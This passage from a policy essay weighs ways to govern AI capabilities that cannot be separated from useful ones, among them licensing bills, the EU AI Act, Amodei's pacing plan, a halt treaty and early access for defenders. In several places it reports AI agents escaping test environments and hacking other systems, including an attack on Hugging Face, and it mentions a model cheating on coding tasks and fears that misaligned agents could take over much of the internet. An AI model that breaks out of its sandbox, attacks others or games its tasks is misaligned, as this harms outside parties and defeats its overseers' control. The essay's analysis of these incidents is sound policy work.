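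The answer to the problem of drawing the line is weaker. Fraud involves deceiving someone, and a court can later examine what happened. A company that only wants a better programming model deceives nobody, but the model may also become good at AI research, which consists largely of programming. A law based on the company's aim would not cover this model, while one based on the model's abilities might forbid some of the most valuable products on sale.

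Companies would also lose more than Forethought suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on AI to help build better AI, so they would have strong reasons to test the limits of the rule.

The proposal would create separation in design by giving people different kinds of systems, and separation in incentives by making those systems more profitable to build. It would fail if the best forecaster or policy adviser were a general-purpose model that was equally good at AI research. Chess and Go are weak evidence against this possibility because, unlike most policy questions, they have fixed rules and a clear winner. Forethought admits that it may be too hard to cover every dangerous capability, or to stop others from retraining a permitted model into a forbidden one.

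The June order favours one beneficial kind of AI in a small way. It directs budget officials to look for federal grant money for developers of advanced AI that detects software flaws. But attackers also need to find flaws, which makes it hard to choose what to subsidise.

### A company that sells code repair

Suppose a company has a model that is excellent at finding and patching flaws in code, but can also turn some of those flaws into working attacks.

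If the law covers only harmful uses, the company can immediately sell the model to anyone. A customer who uses it to attack a hospital commits a crime, but the company has no duty to make the attack harder. This policy burdens the company and its honest customers the least, but it also gives the hospital the least protection.

Under a training duty, the company would drop exercises that reward complete exploits and keep those that reward finding a crash and fixing it. Its customers would probably lose little, since a crash is often enough to convince a program's maintainers that a flaw is real. But Opus 5 built many working exploits without deliberate training on hacking, so the company's model would probably need other safeguards too.

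An access standard would require the company to keep the weights on its own servers and find out who is requesting access. Having an open-source program's code doesn't show that someone works on it, because anyone can download it. But the company could ask volunteers to show that they can approve changes to the project, which is easier for them than providing a corporate security certificate. It could then send patches, and any exploits needed to test them, only to people who can approve changes. If the NSA's tests put the model above the threshold, the company could also offer it to the government for 30 days. That is about a sixth of the half-year by which open-weight models trail in hacking.

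Under differential development, the company might qualify for a grant because its model finds flaws. But the model can repair almost any program, including those that train AI models, so Forethought's project might forbid the training run if it was large enough. The company could instead sell a narrower tool, such as one that repaired only web servers, but it would lose customers who wanted help with other programs.

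For this company I would choose the access standard. I would add the training duty if it imposed little burden, because a model with weaker exploit skills can have looser safeguards. Neither policy would help much once criminals could download an equally good model. At that point, the company should make its model as easy as possible for maintainers to use, including the small businesses and open-source volunteers for whom CSIS wants Congress to fund repairs.

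## Policies that suit an inseparable danger

An access standard protects people only while a company can keep its model away from criminals. If every sufficiently good product has a dangerous capability, and others soon copy each product, governments have two options left. They can control AI development as a whole, with measures from compulsory tests to a complete halt, or they can accept that the capability will spread and prepare for it.

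Some people who build the models already think access controls are failing. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

### Testing and licensing

Under a licensing system, a regulator tests the whole model and decides whether the developer may go ahead. The regulator doesn't have to know whether the developer could have removed the dangerous part. In June, Amodei asked for compulsory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

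By December, members of Congress had written three bills along these lines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
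| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests against government standards before the company or its customers use a model |

A licence required only for release would not prevent accidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well as before release, and would make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, about three times as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models.

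If the danger proves separable, licensing will have delayed some products that developers could have made safe more cheaply. A regulator could reduce the delay by approving models faster when the developer has removed the dangerous capability, which would also give developers a reason to try. Licensing can keep an unsafe foreign product off the American market and stop an American company from publishing its weights, but it can't stop a Chinese company from putting weights online.

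Congress may not pass any of these bills. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump would still have to sign any bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws in return for federal powers. None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws.

### What the European Commission can do

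The European Union already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

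The EU's AI Act would cap a fine on Anthropic at 3% of its revenue in the previous financial year, which is rather small for a company growing so fast. A fine imposed in 2026 could be at most $138 million, based on 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine imposed in 2027 could exceed $1 billion. Losing its European customers would probably hurt the company more than either fine.

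The Commission may use these powers soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law doesn't cover such tests. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's servers are certainly acting in the real world. The companies could reply that "real-world conditions" refers to deliberate trials of a product outside the laboratory, and that nobody meant these agents to leave it. If they are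 right, the Commission can act against a model on sale but not against the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The EU AI Act would have few drawbacks if the danger proved separable, because it lets developers choose how to reduce the risk, including by filtering training data. It also applies to Chinese companies that sell models in the EU. It exempts most open-weight models from some documentation requirements, but not those powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. But restricting a model's access to the market doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

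### The staff letter

Even if licensing makes each model safer, progress may still be too fast for regulators to follow. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed it by then. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever.

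Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported it as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Developing the tools for a slowdown would cost very little even if nobody ever used them. Without a way to check that others have slowed down, no company or country can safely do so first.

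Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company gains more, whatever the other does, if it races, so both race and gain 2 instead of 3.

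A fine of 2 for racing would change this. If its rival slowed down, a company would get 2 after the fine by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If its rival raced, it would get nothing by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both companies would therefore slow down. But the fine wouldn't affect a third company in a country that doesn't impose it.

### Dario Amodei's plan

Amodei proposed a version of such a law on 30 November. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

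The worry about AI speeding up its own development concerns recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he sets out five principles for a law. Michael Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes a newsletter about the AI industry, summarises them in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026):

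1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks of each frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test for dangers in biology, hacking, national security and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run, following a defined procedure.
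3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with nearly the same access as employees would work inside each company and check that it did what it had promised, as bank supervisors do.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** When a model's capabilities reached a set threshold, the company could not continue training or using it unless its safety and security had improved to match.

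For the last of these, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He prefers thresholds because they let a company speed up by making its models safer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested letting CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, decide when a pause is justified. Parekh points out that the thresholds and the power to block training would together come close to a licence to train.

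This makes the plan much stronger than a duty to withhold hacking exercises, because the government could stop a model that had become dangerous as a by-product. The plan also covers models that are never sold. But the thresholds work only if safety can catch up with capability, and if it never does, they become a halt.

Anthropic has started by applying a milder version to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November to at least January and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin,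 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors apparently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026) reports an exception to the 14-day rule that lets staff use the new model immediately for safety and security research. The exception is awkward because it requires the company to separate safety research from research that improves capabilities. A tool that shows why a model cheats on coding tasks makes the next model safer, but it may also make that model better at programming. Embedded evaluators would have to decide which kind of research each project was.

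### The objection of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that suit it. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan doesn't work at all for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are building.

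Fixed costs do favour large companies. If tests and audits cost $100 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would pay about 0.1% of its annualised revenue, while a start-up with $50 million in annual sales would pay twice its revenue. But Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that adapts a small model to handle insurance claims would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic, since the law would start to burden that company just as it became a serious competitor.

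VandeHei and Allen raise the opposite worry, that smaller models people can download and customise may be dangerous too. A law that satisfied Sacks by exempting every small developer would not cover those models.

Anthropic's interest in the rules is a reason to let somebody else set the thresholds, but not to reject the rules, because they would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training. OpenAI's proposal from the same day is weaker on government control. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement.

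### How much time a wait buys

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down could give safety research "an extra year or two". *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposed wait in a mathematical model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It finds that a 60-day wait after each new AI model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

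The delay is short because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of *w* days, the company completes work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses only

*w* · (1 − 1/*s*)

days. With a 60-day wait and a new model that makes research 1.5 times as fast, the loss is 20 days. Six such waits would lose 120 days of progress, not 360. This is far simpler than the model that Gould and Bostock used, but it shows why the wait is weaker than it sounds.

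If a 90-day wait caused a total delay 50% longer than a 60-day one did, that delay would still be only about six months. But the wait is also meant to let evaluators examine a model before it starts shaping its successor. Finding one serious fault in that time could matter more than the delay itself. The thresholds, unlike the wait, could hold a company back for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

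If the danger proves separable, slowing down will have postponed better medicines and cheaper software for no good reason. It could also shrink American companies' lead over Chinese ones, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. To address the remaining risk, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China while negotiating with its government about safety.

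### The Manchester Compact

On the day Amodei published his plan, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

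The G20 is a sensible place for this because the United States and China both belong to it. But it works by consensus and can't punish a member that breaks an agreement, so each government would have to enforce the Compact at home. Britain may take some time to do this, because *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

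A promise of human control is also easy to sign, because governments can disagree about whether a person who approves a thousand actions an hour is in control. The promise to disclose incidents is more useful, because it is specific and other countries might notice if a government broke it. Governments would lose almost nothing by keeping that promise if the danger proved separable. The Compact would do little about open-weight models unless members also agreed on which ones developers may publish.

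### Public or international ownership

A government that distrusts both the companies and its rivals could take over frontier development, alone or with other countries. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other advanced AI development within their borders. This follows the logic of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which would have made any uranium mine outside the international authority a violation.

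Joint ownership is the only policy here that gives rivals a share in what they would otherwise race to build. China might accept limits on its own laboratories in return for access to the shared laboratory's results. Countries that stayed out would still be a problem, and members would have to monitor sales of advanced chips to find secret projects. Members could ban the publication of new model weights, but they could not recall weights that had already been published.

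If the danger is separable, this policy is too broad, because it would put harmless models under the same monopoly. Forethought objects to broad bans for the same reason. A single laboratory would have fewer competitors to notice its mistakes, and whoever controlled it would control a very powerful technology. A purely national takeover has most of these drawbacks without the main benefit, since it leaves the race with other countries unchanged.

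### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. If an AI far more capable than people pursued the wrong goals, people might have no chance to correct it. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such an AI, so MIRI wants AI development to stop well before that point.

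In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Olle Häggström makes the same argument by imagining a drive through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. A driver who only slows down still reaches the edge. Häggström calls Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

MIRI has drafted a treaty to enforce a halt, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need monitoring, and people could keep using existing AI systems.

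To enforce the limits, governments would track advanced chips and monitor any group of them more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. The threshold is low so that a small hidden group couldn't break the treaty quickly. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 16 chips would take roughly five years to reach the banned level. Hundreds of such groups working together could reach it quickly, so inspectors would also look for unusual purchases of chips.

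The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods let developers train the same model with less computing power. This ban is the treaty's most intrusive part, and inspectors can't check what a mathematician is working on at home as easily as they can count chips. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Existing open-weight models are another weakness, because the treaty would limit further training of them but anyone with a copy could still use them for hacking.

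Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

If the danger is separable, a halt gives up more than any of the other policies. Suppose each year of delay means 5 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented (an invented number). Measured only in lives, a one-year halt would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, because 5 million is roughly 0.06% of the 8 billion people alive. Supporters and opponents of a halt could both accept that arithmetic. They disagree mostly about whether a halt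 would reduce the danger at all, or would only let whichever government cheated take the lead.

### A head start for defenders

All these controls depend on somebody stopping or delaying a developer, whereas preparation assumes the capability will arrive anyway. Slowing and preparing can work together. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said companies might have to slow down to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities.

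Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is the largest attempt at this so far. The aim was to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at the model's prices.

By May, Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities had reached about 3.6 times its 2025 level. The rise is weak evidence of the model's skill because people were also searching harder, but this doesn't weaken the case for preparation, since flaws found that way are just as useful to fix. Anthropic has also used its models on its own systems, where it says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

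Early access helps most when defenders find flaws quickly and software companies have enough staff to fix them, because users also need time to install the fixes before attackers catch up. As an invented example, suppose defenders have a head start of 26 weeks, each fix takes 6 weeks to write, and the number of unprotected computers then halves every 4 weeks. If defenders find a flaw on the first day, users have 20 weeks to install the fix, and only 1 computer in 32 remains unprotected when attackers catch up. If defenders find it in week 20, the fix comes out just as the head start ends, and every computer is still unprotected.

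Some software takes far longer than half a year to protect. At the end of November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. The National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade of the standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Replacing encryption throughout banks, phones and government networks takes years, and spies can record messages now and decrypt them later.

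If hacking skill turns out to be separable from programming skill, very little of the effort spent repairing software will be wasted, because the repairs also protect against human attackers. Nobody has to enforce the policy, though the model's owner decides who gets early access and may overlook small organisations. Fixes to shared software also protect people in rival countries. Preparation suits a world with open-weight models because it needs only about half a year before they catch up and doesn't require stopping them.

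### Why preparation is harder in biology

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers at almost no cost, but people can't be protected from a new virus this way. On 11 January 2020, scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the American company Moderna designed a vaccine within days. Yet no Western country authorised a fully tested vaccine until Britain did on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. By then, about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts.

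Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI that designed vaccines faster would have saved only a few days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that could be too slow for a bad epidemic. If infections doubled every six days and nothing slowed them, they would grow about 100,000-fold in 100 days.

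Defenders against engineered viruses would also have to guess which of an immense number of possible viruses an attacker might choose. Creating one to study it could accidentally cause the kind of outbreak they were trying to prevent. A team protecting a browser, by contrast, can search the browser's code for flaws, and attackers can no longer exploit the ones it fixes.

The most useful preparations in biology work against many diseases. Companies that make DNA can check their orders, hospitals can stockpile good masks, building owners can filter the air, and cities can test sewage to detect outbreaks early. These measures would save lives in ordinary epidemics even if no AI model ever helped anyone make a weapon, but they take years of public spending, and early access to a model speeds them up very little. If dangerous biological skill comes with ordinary scientific skill, the case for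 testing and licensing models before anyone can download them is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking.
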